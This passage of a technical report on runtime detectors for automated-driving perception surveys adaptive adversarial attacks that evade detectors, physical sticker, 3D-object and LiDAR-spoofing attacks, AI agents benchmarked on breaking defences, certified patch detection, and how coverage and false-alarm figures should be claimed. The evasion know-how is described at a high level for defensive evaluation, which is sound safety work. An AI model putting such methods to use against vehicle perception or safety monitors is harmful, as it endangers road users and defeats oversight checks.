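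One of the thirteen was the noise-based detector that Hosseini and colleagues had attacked. They ran the adaptive test its designers had suggested, and at the highest noise level the detector still caught 88.2% of the images with a 5% false alarm rate. Their own imitation attack reduced this to 0.0% at the same setting. Both count as adaptive attacks, so an engineer can't tell from the word "adaptive" alone how hard the testers tried to get past a detector.

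*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability. Adversarial training, which teaches the model to classify attacked images correctly, has survived strong tests, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and its protection doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

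Detection sounds easier than classification, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image and not what the image shows. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is smaller than it seems. Suppose a model with a detector is robust up to a distance of 8 steps per pixel. That means it accepts the original image x and classifies it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies every version of x altered by up to 8 steps. This is enough to construct a classifier that never rejects an image and is correct for every alteration of up to 4 steps:

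1. Take an altered image within 4 steps of the unknown original x. If the detector accepts it, use the model's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within 4 steps of it for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is within 4 steps.
3. Use the model's answer for the accepted image. That image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from x, so the answer must be correct.

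The new classifier is robust on at least as many images as the original detector was. A similar argument works in the other direction, so robust detection and robust classification are equally hard, apart from the factor of two in distance and the computing time.

Computing time is an important limit. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which can take up to nine values within 4 steps. The number of images to check in an exhaustive search in step 2 would have more than 2,900 digits, and nobody knows an efficient search that is sure to succeed. The proof therefore doesn't provide a usable classifier or show that robust detectors are impossible. Tramèr argues that it should still make people sceptical of claims that a detector is robust. A shortage of training data seems to be what has held robust classifiers back so far, and the construction needs more computing but no additional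 data.

An engineer can use this result to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible, by comparing the robustness claimed at distance ε with that of the best known classifier at half the distance. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any in existence. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues. Its results on CIFAR-10 implied a robust accuracy of at least 81%, whereas the best classifier at half the distance reached 59%. Another detector, published in 2021, had 5% classification errors, 19% misses and 20% false alarms. Subtracting all three from 100% gives an implied robust accuracy of at least 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier. Its designers had tested it with an adaptive attack, but the attack was almost certainly too weak.

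The proof doesn't cover stickers and printed patches, the attacks that matter most on a road. Patches are usually measured by the area they cover, and this measure doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which Step 3 relies on to add two distances.

### Detectors reported to hold up

Some designers have attacked their own detectors and reported good results. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) describes a detector that tracks how an image's activations move from layer to layer. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classifies the movement as normal or abnormal. The detector caught almost all successful attacks by attackers unaware of it, and its lowest detection rate under two adaptive attacks was 85%.

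The first attack used only whether the detector had raised an alarm, and it turned 6.8% of the detected images into undetected ones. The second used knowledge of which features the detector relies on and succeeded for 14%. Both figures are for a network that Karkar and colleagues trained to make detection easier. On the same network with ordinary training, the first attack succeeded for 16.5% of detected images, enough to lower the detection rate to slightly below 85%. They gave no figure for the stronger second attack on the ordinarily trained network.

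The attacks were also limited in method. A random forest makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, so its output doesn't change smoothly as the image changes, and an attack can't easily use gradients to fool it. Karkar and colleagues therefore attacked the network and the detector in separate steps, and they acknowledge that a method made for random forests might do better. On the other hand, they left out the detector's best version, which combines two forests and should be harder to fool. The 85% figure comes from two limited attacks on small photographs, and it may not hold against another.

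Defences against patches show a similar pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks get past many of them, but that defences built on very complex or partly random models hold up better. The paper's explanation is that such models make it hard to work out how to improve a patch. This hinders today's attackers, but an effective patch may still exist. Carlini and Wagner had the same kind of difficulty with dropout and got round it on their second attempt.

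*SpaNN* (2025) gives somewhat stronger evidence for a patch detector. Its designers tested it against an attack aimed at it, and it still detected more patches than competing methods that the attack had not targeted. The test used single patches, with five for each attack setting.

Other detectors look for the repeated, similar queries used to develop an attack. An attacker who can't see inside a model can send it many slightly different images and learn from the answers. A detector can catch this by comparing each image with earlier ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on such a detector succeeded only by adding a lot of noise, which it says defeats the purpose. This defence suits an online service that receives all the queries. A detector in a car wouldn't receive the images that an attacker had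 tested on another car of the same model, and a road sign can carry visible marks without arousing suspicion.

A defence that an attack does not fully defeat may still be too inaccurate to use. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a hardened detector of product defects. Under a fully adaptive attack, its AUROC was between 55% and 67% on three datasets, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

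### A recent OOD detector under attack

Combining several scores could be safer than relying on one, because the attacker has to satisfy all of them. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines the energy of the logits, the closeness of the decision to a boundary, and the stability of the prediction under flips and crops of the image. Against attacks aimed only at the classifier, the combination had the best average AUROC of the methods compared, on each of four ImageNet models.

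They then attacked the classifier and their own detector together, with changes of at most 4/255. The table shows the share of images that the classifier got wrong without an alarm, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Model | Attack on the classifier only | Best attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| **RegNet** | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| **ViT-B/16** | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| **Swin-T** | 16.3% | 99.3% |

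Gursoy and Mansard state that the detector isn't robust to this attack. Swin-T looked by far the safest model in the first test but was the worst in the second.

The attack's strength depended heavily on how it balanced its two goals. When it put too much weight on avoiding detection, the share for Swin-T dropped from 99.3% to 21.6%. An evaluator who tried only that setting would have greatly overestimated the detector. The altered images also passed several other detectors, including the energy and softmax scores, at least 99% of the time, though the attack did not target them. All these scores come from the same network, so one well-designed change can affect them together.

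### AI agents that test defences

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could break defences on their own. The best combination of AI agents broke 87% of defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises and 37% of those in their original research code.

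Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain where agents failed on an earlier version of the benchmark, which contains 51 implementations from research code and 24 exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and it succeeds if its altered images reduce the model's accuracy to less than half the original level. The best agent broke 11 of the 51 research implementations. Many attempts failed at the programming stage, before any real attack began. For instance, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, and a defence that survives because its code is outdated hasn't been shown to be robust.

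The agents ran on models from early 2025. Current models are much better at programming, so agents can probably break well over 37% of research defences by now. In the earlier version, an attempt on one defence cost about $0.50 to $4. At that price, a manufacturer could have agents attack every new version of a detector before release, though attackers can use the same tools. A successful attack would reveal a weakness, but if the agents failed, human experts would still need to test the detector.

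### Attacks in the physical world

In the experiments above, the attacker controls every pixel, but on a road an attacker can only change an object or the light that reaches a sensor, without direct control over what the sensor records. Printing alters colours, and the distance, angle and lighting change as the car approaches.

The attack also has to keep working over time. Suppose a sticker misleads the model without triggering an alarm in 90% of images, and each image is independent of the others. At 30 images per second, the chance that it succeeds in every image for one second is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Real images of the same sticker resemble each other, so the true chance would be higher, and an attack may not need to succeed in every image. The attacker must avoid every alarm if the runtime monitor reacts to a single one, but can trigger a few if the monitor waits for several in a row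 to reduce false alarms.

In other ways, attacks are easier on the road. The change doesn't have to be invisible, because drivers are used to stickers and graffiti. Most robustness results depend on a limit ε on the size of the change, which has no natural counterpart on the road.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their research classifier classified it as a different sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

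Commercial vehicles have proved harder to fool consistently. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition systems in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most didn't carry over to other systems, and overall success was much lower than the academic results suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to hide it during the car's whole approach. The same memory might help an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there.

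Attackers can also target LiDAR by sending laser light back at the sensor to create false points or make real objects disappear. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine LiDAR models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Some newer models vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it much harder to place false points precisely. But the team also found an object-removal attack that worked on newer sensors.

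A car with both a camera and LiDAR can compare their outputs, so an attack on the camera alone may show up as a disagreement. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors at once with a single object, which such a comparison would not reveal. They optimised the shape of ordinary-looking obstacles so that perception systems combining the two sensors would fail to detect them, and succeeded in more than 90% of cases. They also 3D-printed such an object and recorded it with real sensors. In simulation, a car running an industry-grade driving system hit the object every time.

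These four experiments mainly targeted the perception system itself. A physical attack that also has to avoid a good input detector would be harder to build, but how much harder is an open question, because most attacks on detectors have used digital images.

### What a sound adaptive evaluation requires

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing with the strongest known attacks, showing that attacks designed with knowledge of the detector fail, and using more than one dataset. They also ask designers to publish their code and to report detection rates together with false alarm rates, including at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms. A false alarm rate of 1% per image is still far too high for a car, so an evaluation for a vehicle should use the detection threshold that will run in it.

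According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), a credible evaluation attacks each detector directly, checks that the changes stay within the stated limits, and reports how often the attack fooled the model. Without that last figure, a detector may look strong only because the attack was weak. Testers can also check the attack by raising ε, the limit on those changes. An attack that fails even with no limit is faulty, because an attacker could then replace a picture of a pedestrian with an ordinary picture of an empty road, which would mislead the model and which the detector would score as normal.

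Testers should attack the complete system, including any logic that combines alarms over time. In the 50 km/h emergency brake example, an attack would succeed against both the model and the monitor if the model missed the pedestrian until it was too late to brake in time and the monitor raised no useful alarm. Testers should count successes per approach to the pedestrian instead of per image, and vary the distance, lighting and angle. They should try several settings and several kinds of attack, beginning with simple ones, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. It also helps if the testers are not the designers, because designers have less reason to keep going after a failed attempt. Testers need a new attack each time the model or detector is retrained, because the old attack was aimed at the previous version.

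The test report should describe what the attackers knew, how long they worked and the best result they achieved. If they got past the monitor on 15% of approaches, a more skilled team could do at least as well. The remaining 85% is therefore an upper limit on the detection rate under those conditions and can't serve as a measured coverage figure.

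## Whether coverage can be claimed against an attacker

Memory chips often carry a parity bit, an extra bit that records whether the number of 1s in a stored word is odd or even. If a random fault flips one bit, the parity no longer matches and the chip reports an error. This can give useful diagnostic coverage because many random faults flip a single bit. But if two bits flip, the parity matches again and the chip misses the error. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, cite an evaluation in which single-bit parity failed to protect a cipher against a laser, which typically flips several neighbouring bits at once. They also mention lockstep microcontrollers, which run each calculation twice and compare the results. Researchers have disturbed even lockstep chips with ASIL D certification by injecting faults. Engineers can't use these mechanisms' coverage of random faults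 to predict how well they will work against an attacker.

### The average and the worst case

Diagnostic coverage is a weighted average over the dangerous errors that occur in service, but an attacker ignores the weights and picks the input. Let c(x) be 1 if the detector catches the error on input x and 0 if it misses it. If A is the set of dangerous inputs that the threat model allows, the coverage against that attacker is

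worst-case coverage = min c(x) over all x in A

The hypothetical detector from the coverage calculation caught 99% of the errors caused by blur but only 30% of those caused by novel objects. An attacker who can choose the type of error will use a novel object every time, so coverage against that attacker is 30%, regardless of how often each type of error occurs on the road.

Even 30% is an average over many novel objects. An attacker who can also choose the object and test it on a car beforehand will use one that the detector misses, so coverage is zero. If a detector always gives the same result for the same input, its worst-case coverage is 0% if A contains a single miss and 100% otherwise. A percentage in between makes sense only as an average over something the attacker doesn't control, such as the light, the exact angle of approach or random noise inside the detector. Such a percentage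 is also meaningless without the threat model, because adding attacks to A can lower the minimum but never raise it.

### One attack and many cars

Failure-rate calculations multiply probabilities, assuming that failures are independent. Suppose 10,000 cars with the same software pass a stop sign every day. Someone has put a sticker on the sign that misleads the model, and the detector caught 99% of such stickers in tests. If each pass were an independent draw, the fleet would have about 100 undetected errors a day. But all the cars record nearly the same image, so the detector will tend to catch the sticker in almost every car or miss it in almost every car. If the attacker picked the sticker blindly, there is roughly a 99% chance of hardly any undetected errors and a 1% chance of nearly 10,000 a day. If the attacker bought a car of the same model and tried stickers until the detector missed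 one, the fleet will likely have nearly 10,000 undetected errors a day until someone cleans the sign.

Under the common-cause formula, DC = (1 − β) × c, coverage also approaches zero against an adaptive attack, however large c is. The attack uses one input to defeat both the model and the detector, so β approaches 1.

The rate of attacks can also rise suddenly once someone publishes a method. Breier and Hou study attacks on a car's electronics, such as measuring a chip's power consumption to recover a key. The first attacker may need weeks or months to work out the method, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. A printed pattern is even easier to copy, because a follower can download it. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, which leaves time for someone to publish an attack. A fleet's record of 100 million kilometres without an attack is also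 weak evidence, since it may only show that nobody has tried.

Engineers could exclude attacks from the coverage figure and leave them to a security assessment, state a figure that holds only for a particular attacker and period, or give detectors no numerical credit against attacks.

### Leaving attacks to the security assessment

Current standards mostly treat safety and security separately. An approved ISO project repeats the scope text of ISO 21448, including its exclusion of cybersecurity threats. Śliwiński, Kosmowski and Piesik (2019) argue that safety and security are different groups of requirements, so engineers should not integrate the two analyses directly. They propose using the system's security level as an additional input to the safety analysis. Malm, Berger and colleagues, in *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*, also find that the two disciplines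 have different objectives, but want the disciplines to cooperate, especially when identifying and treating risks.

The main advantage of leaving attacks out of the coverage figure is that new attacks do not invalidate it. A detector that catches 95% of stuck camera rows still does so after somebody publishes a new adversarial sticker. However, the figure then depends on security work done elsewhere. The OPC Foundation, which publishes industrial communication standards, states this in a functional safety specification. The specification covers no measures against attack, but requires that risk to be adequately reduced for the specification to be applied meaningfully.

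Sticker attacks can still go unaddressed if the safety engineers leave them to security, while the security engineers see a detector with "90% coverage" in the safety case and assume that it handles stickers. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, try to prevent this by running both analyses side by side on the same perception system. In their security table, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and the risk as high. Their safety table lists the same weakness as a hazard with its own safety goal. They list detection as one treatment for a crafted object placed in the scene, but give no percentage for it.

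### What an attack feasibility rating measures

The "medium" in that table is an attack feasibility rating. Under ISO/SAE 21434, security engineers identify the damage an attack could do and the attack paths, or sequences of steps, that would lead to it. They rate each path's feasibility as very low, low, medium or high, then combine this with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The most detailed of the standard's three example methods for rating feasibility is the attack-potential approach, which adds up points for five kinds of effort. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

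The table applies the standard's example points to an invented sticker attack. The first attacker is an expert who spends three months developing the pattern. The follower downloads and prints it.

| Factor | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Elapsed time** | 17 | 0 |
| **Expertise** | 6 | 0 |
| **Knowledge of the system (public)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Window of opportunity (unlimited)** | 0 | 0 |
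| **Equipment (standard)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Total and rating** | 23, low | 0, high |

These ratings measure how much effort an attack takes, not how often anyone will attempt it. An attack rated "high" isn't necessarily likely this year, and a "low" rating doesn't rule out an attack by a determined group with a reason to try. The points can't be treated as probabilities either. If the expert had needed four weeks instead of three months, the elapsed-time score would have dropped from 17 to 4, and the rating would have jumped from low to high. The ratings of different paths also aren't added together. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that the most feasible path sets the rating for the whole threat.

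It is easy to confuse the feasibility of an attack with its likelihood. In a worked example, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates the feasibility of an attack path as high, then calls the path's likelihood high when calculating the risk. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure the effort needed to attack machine learning models in autonomous vehicles. They concluded that no single value could represent this effort and reported four values.

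The choice of method can affect the rating more than the attack does. Breier and Hou show that every attack requiring physical access gets a very low rating under the other two example methods. In one, this is true by definition. In the other, the rating is the product of four scores, which is at most 0.91 for a physical attack, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. An analyst who classes a sticker as a physical attack would therefore rate it very low under either method, whether or not the car has a detector.

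The most feasible attack path sets the rating, so a detector can lower the rating only by blocking that path. Breier and Hou say that one path dominates another if it can do at least as much damage and requires no more of any of the five kinds of effort. For example, if a car relies on its camera to find stop signs, an attacker could unscrew the sign. That has much the same effect on the car as a sticker that hides the sign from the model, so even an excellent sticker detector might leave the rating unchanged.

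### A figure with conditions

The argument for stating a coverage figure anyway is that it helps engineers choose between designs. If testers defeat one detector on every approach and another on 15% of approaches, giving both the same credit removes a reason to pay for the better one. Breier and Hou make a similar complaint about the two methods that give physical attacks a default rating. Both methods give the same rating to an attack on a fleet-wide key exposed through an open debug port and an attack on a key inside an evaluated secure chip.

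Their remedy is close to a conditional figure, but it adjusts the feasibility rating rather than producing a percentage. An analyst may count a component's resistance only if there is evidence for it. If a successful attack would have major or severe consequences and spread beyond one car, the evidence must be test results from hardware and software representative of production. The analyst reopens the decision if the architecture or the assumed attackers change, if the component has a new key or security decision to protect, or if someone publishes an attack on the same family of components.

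One of their rules, however, removes much of the credit a detector could otherwise receive. They rate an attack by the effort needed to repeat it after someone else has developed it, unless evidence shows that each attacker must redo the difficult part for every car. A printed pattern that works on every car of a model does not have to be redeveloped for each one. Once the pattern is known, even three months of expert work to develop it would not count, and the rating would be high.

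A coverage figure that applies only to a particular attack also needs an expiry date, because attack methods improve while the detector stays the same. Any date is partly a guess, since a better attack could appear at any time. The conditions also tend to get lost. For example, someone might copy "85% against one printed patch, valid until December 2027" into a spreadsheet of failure rates as just "85%".

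### No numerical credit

Giving no credit avoids that problem, and published results support it. In the first broad test, attackers with full knowledge got past all ten detectors. "Silent failure", a *Processing Magazine* article on industrial plants, argues that a SIL is a quantified claim about risk reduction and becomes meaningless if its assumptions are invalid. A detector's coverage figure normally rests on the assumption that nobody chooses inputs to defeat the detector.

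Breier and Hou apply a milder version of this rule. Until the required evidence exists, they give no credit for a component's resistance and rate the attack as if a follower already had a working method. A description of the countermeasures doesn't count as evidence, because it shows that protection exists but not how strong it is.

Zero is the most defensible coverage value for the failure-rate calculation, because no percentage from a finite test can establish the minimum over all allowed inputs. The drawback is that a manufacturer who gets no credit for a detector may leave it out, even if it would stop careless or poorly equipped attackers. The test results can still go into the security assessment, where engineers can judge them together with the threat model.

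### What certified detection proves

A proof could cover the attacks that testers never tried. Certified detection provides one for a precisely defined set of changes, most usefully for patches. The attacker may change every pixel inside one square of limited size, anywhere in the image, and nothing outside it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, describe the basic method:

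1. The detector makes many copies of the image, each with a different region masked. It places the masks so that at least one of them completely covers any allowed patch.
2. The model classifies the original image and every copy. If any copy gets a different label from the full image, the detector raises an alarm.
3. Before deployment, engineers run the same procedure on labelled test images. They certify an image if every masked copy gets the correct label.

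Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image and the model gives a wrong label. One mask covers the whole patch, and the patched image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask, which the model labels correctly. This correct label differs from the wrong one, so the detector raises an alarm. The proof doesn't depend on what is printed on the patch or how much the attacker knows.

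The basic method can't certify an image if any masked copy gets a wrong label. HiCert, Zhou and colleagues' method, also certifies such images if the model has low confidence in all the wrong labels. But it must raise an alarm whenever the model has low confidence in its label for any masked copy. The table gives their results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. The model classifies 82.5% of clean images correctly, so no figure in the middle column can be higher than that.

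| Detector | Images classified correctly and certified | False alarms on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic method** | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| **HiCert, confidence threshold 0.5** | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| **HiCert, confidence threshold 0.8** | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| **HiCert, confidence threshold 0.9** | 82.4% | 83.4% |

With a threshold of 0.8, nearly every correctly classified image has a guarantee, but the detector rejects almost half of those images even without tampering. At a threshold of 1, it would both certify and reject every image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) likewise notes that systems with certified detection must often use their fallback. On German traffic signs, where the model is 97.5% accurate, the basic method certified 74.3% of images and HiCert certified 91.7% at the 0.8 threshold.

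For each certified image, the guarantee covers every allowed patch, but these certified rates are averages over test images. On ImageNet at the 0.8 threshold, HiCert certified 93.8% of all images, including some that the model gets wrong. An attacker who can choose the scene will look among the other 6.2%. When Zhou and colleagues attacked images that the basic method couldn't certify, they succeeded on almost all of those from ImageNet and more than a quarter of the traffic signs.

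The guarantee also covers only a small patch. If a sign 60 cm wide fills the image, a 2% patch is a square with sides of about 8.6 cm. The guarantee does not cover two stickers of that size or a single larger one.

Another limit is that engineers need the true label to certify an image, so they can't do it while the car is driving. The newest work, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), addresses this with a method that masks up to four regions at once, tries to recover the correct label, and issues a certificate for the current camera image. The method assumes that the image is either clean or carries one patch of the allowed size. On ImageNet pictures that an actual attack had caused the model to misclassify, it recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% when the patch covered 0.5% of the image, and 24.8% when it covered 2%. An existing masking method certified none of them.

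MRCert loses little accuracy on clean images. It classifies 81.3% of them correctly, compared with 71.4% for a competing method that can also certify attacked images. But certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres.

Other proofs cover small changes spread across the whole image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the model's margin q, the lead of its top category over the runner-up. If L limits how fast the model's output can change, c is a fixed constant, and a change δ turns a clean image x into an altered image x′ with a different label, then

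q(x′) + q(x) ≤ c L ‖δ‖

Neither margin can be negative, so a successful small change always leaves a small margin, and the detector raises an alarm on every image whose margin is that small. On CIFAR-10, with a network designed to have a known L, the detector caught every successful attack within the bound. The false alarm rate was 10.5% for a bound of 0.1 and 95% for a bound of 1.0. Even the larger bound is tiny, because changing one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1, its full brightness range, uses it up.

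For ordinary networks, nobody can calculate a useful L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it for each image. On CIFAR-10, the detector still caught every attack they tried within the bound, but the proof applied to only 62–82% of those attacks. Checking whether the proof applies requires the original clean image, which a car doesn't have.

All these guarantees are for image classifiers, so the makers of a pedestrian detector could not simply adopt the published rates.

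### A sample claim

For the car with emergency braking, a defensible claim about attacks would have to be fairly long. With invented details, it might read:

> This claim covers an attacker who places one flat printed patch, no larger than 30 × 30 cm, on or beside a pedestrian. The attacker owns the same type of car and knows everything about its software, but can't alter the victim's car. Two independent teams spent twelve weeks attacking both version 4.2 of the pedestrian model and its runtime monitor at once. They tested their patches on a closed track, in daylight, at 50 km/h. In 15 of 100 approaches with the best patch, the car neither detected the pedestrian nor raised an alarm in time. Stronger patches may exist. The manufacturer claims no diagnostic coverage against attacks and rates the feasibility of this one as high, because anyone can copy the patch. The claim expires twelve months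 after the last test, or earlier if the manufacturer changes the pedestrian model, the detector, the threshold or the camera, if anyone publishes an attack on a detector of this type, or if the manufacturer receives a report of a suspected attack from the fleet.

Once the claim lapses, the engineers should assume that the detector stops no patches at all until new tests show otherwise.

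## False alarms and the cost to availability

A lower threshold causes more false alarms, and each one may brake the car, switch off a function or distract the driver. If there are too many, people will turn the detector off.

### From images to hours and trips

Benchmarks measure false alarms per image, but drivers experience them per hour or per trip. An emergency braking camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 images an hour.

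| False alarm rate per image | False alarms per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 5,400 | 0.7 seconds |
| **0.1%** | 108 | 33 seconds |
| **1 in 100,000** | 1.08 | 56 minutes |
| **1 in a million** | 0.108 | 9 hours |

Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 5% of normal images score above it, which puts their detectors in the first row. Even at the rate in the last row, about 5% of half-hour trips would include a false alarm, and a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would have 1,080 false alarms daily.

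The effect on availability also depends on how long each alarm interrupts the function. With one false alarm every nine hours, a 30-second interruption makes the function unavailable for about 3 seconds per hour of driving, or 0.09% of the time. If the function instead stays off for the rest of a half-hour trip, much as the car stayed stopped in the simulation by Guerin and colleagues, it is unavailable for about 2.7% of driving time, 30 times as much.

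### Requiring several alarms in a row

A common remedy is to react only when the detector flags several images in a row. If the images were independent, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag three given consecutive images with a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. That would leave about 13 false alarms an hour instead of 5,400.

But consecutive images are far from independent. They are 33 milliseconds apart and show almost the same scene, so whatever made the first one look strange, such as low sun or a dirty lens, is usually still there in the next. Suppose that 5% of images raise a false alarm overall, and that after one alarm the next image also raises one with probability r. The number of separate episodes per hour that last at least three images is then

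108,000 × 0.05 × (1 − r) × r²

| Chance r that the alarm continues | Episodes per hour | Episodes of three images or more |
|---|---|---|
| **5% (independent images)** | 5,130 | 13 |
| **50%** | 2,700 | 675 |
| **95%** | 270 | 244 |
| **99%** | 54 | 53 |

All four rows have the same 5,400 flagged images an hour. With r at 95%, the three-image rule removes only a tenth of the episodes. To get down to one episode an hour, the monitor would have to wait for 111 alarms in a row, which takes 3.7 seconds, and the car would travel about 51 metres before reacting. The rule works well for isolated glitches, such as a single corrupted image, but not for glare that lasts for seconds. An engineer therefore has to measure how long false alarms last in recorded drives before claiming that the rule helps.

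### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector with excellent error rates will mostly raise false alarms if dangerous errors are rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. If π is the share of images with a dangerous error, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

P(dangerous error | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The same calculation works with events per hour. The earlier example used an invented figure of one dangerous error in 1,000 hours. A detector that catches 95% of these errors and has a false alarm rate of one in a million per image would raise 0.00095 correct alarms and 0.108 false alarms an hour. About one in 115 of its alarms would be correct.

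If the false alarm rate is 5% per image and each dangerous error lasts for 20 images, only about one flagged image in 280,000 shows a dangerous error. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm about every 1,050 hours, or one per 114 million images.

A larger share of alarms is real when the car is in difficult conditions. In the earlier low-sun scenario, the model made 0.01 dangerous errors an hour, and about 8% of alarms would be real if the false alarm rate stayed the same, though low sun would probably raise that rate too. The calculation also counts alarms on harmless model errors and on conditions outside the ODD as false, even though the car may be right to stop relying on the function in those conditions.

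### Choosing a threshold by cost

A low share of real alarms doesn't make a detector useless. Suppose a missed dangerous error costs C_M and a false alarm costs C_F, and that reacting to a real error avoids its whole cost. If the probability of a dangerous error is p, silence costs pC_M on average and an alarm costs (1 − p)C_F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should react to anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a dangerous error. If one in 115 alarms is real, or about 0.9%, reacting to them is worthwhile on average. Some individual alarms may still not justify a reaction, because images that score just above the threshold are less likely to show a real error than those that score far above it.

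Few detectors output a reliable probability, so an engineer would compare the total loss from misses and false alarms at several thresholds. The next table uses invented detection and false alarm rates for a model that makes 0.001 dangerous errors an hour. Its last three columns show the average loss per hour, counted in false alarms, for three estimates of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

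| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms per hour | Miss 100 times worse | Miss 1,000 times worse | Miss 10,000 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No detector** | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| **High** | 40% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 6.0 |
| **Medium** | 70% | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3.1 |
| **Low** | 95% | 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

The best threshold changes with each estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The low threshold catches the most errors, but it is worse than having no detector unless a miss is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

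The hardest part is estimating the harm a false alarm does. A dashboard message does little, but if the car brakes hard on a motorway, another vehicle may hit it from behind, so false alarms can injure people as well as missed errors. Suppose one in ten undetected dangerous errors leads to a crash, and correct alarms always come in time to prevent it. The detector with one false alarm in nine hours then prevents more crashes than it causes only if fewer than about one in 1,100 of its false alarms leads to a crash.

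The consequences of a false alarm also depend on what the system can do instead. In the drone experiment by Guerin and colleagues, if the monitor rejects every candidate landing area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. A false alarm on the only safe area could therefore bring it down on a road.

### A monitor built on fuzzy rules

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a 2025 study, shows how hard it is to keep false alarms low while still catching dangerous errors. Its monitor learns rules that link an object detector's mistakes to operating conditions, including the weather, road type, time of day, and image brightness and contrast. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can match a typical set of conditions to varying degrees. People can read the rules, which helps when they have to justify a safety case.

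Training on 6,127 street images produced ten groups of conditions. The object detector was unreliable in two of them, dark city streets at night and certain overcast city scenes by day. The study excluded both from the ODD and tested the monitor on about 2,285 images from the remaining groups. A miss counted as hazardous if the object detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. The table gives each result as a share of all test images.

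| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught (safety gain) | Hazardous misses accepted (residual hazard) | Unneeded alarms (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuzzy rules** | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| **Naive Bayes** | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| **Decision tree** | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| **Neural network** | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| **Random alarms** | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |

The fuzzy monitor reduced availability by far the least, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. These results contradict the abstract's claim that it increased safety more than competing monitors. The study attributes the low gain to the restricted ODD leaving little to improve. However, the neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses in the same ODD, though it raised an alarm on more than three-quarters of all images. Only about one in 160 of its alarms was real, compared with one in 280 for the random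 monitor.

The counts are too small to rank the monitors with confidence. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%, or roughly 9 to 13 images. A monitor that catches 20% of hazardous misses on average could catch none of 11 by chance.

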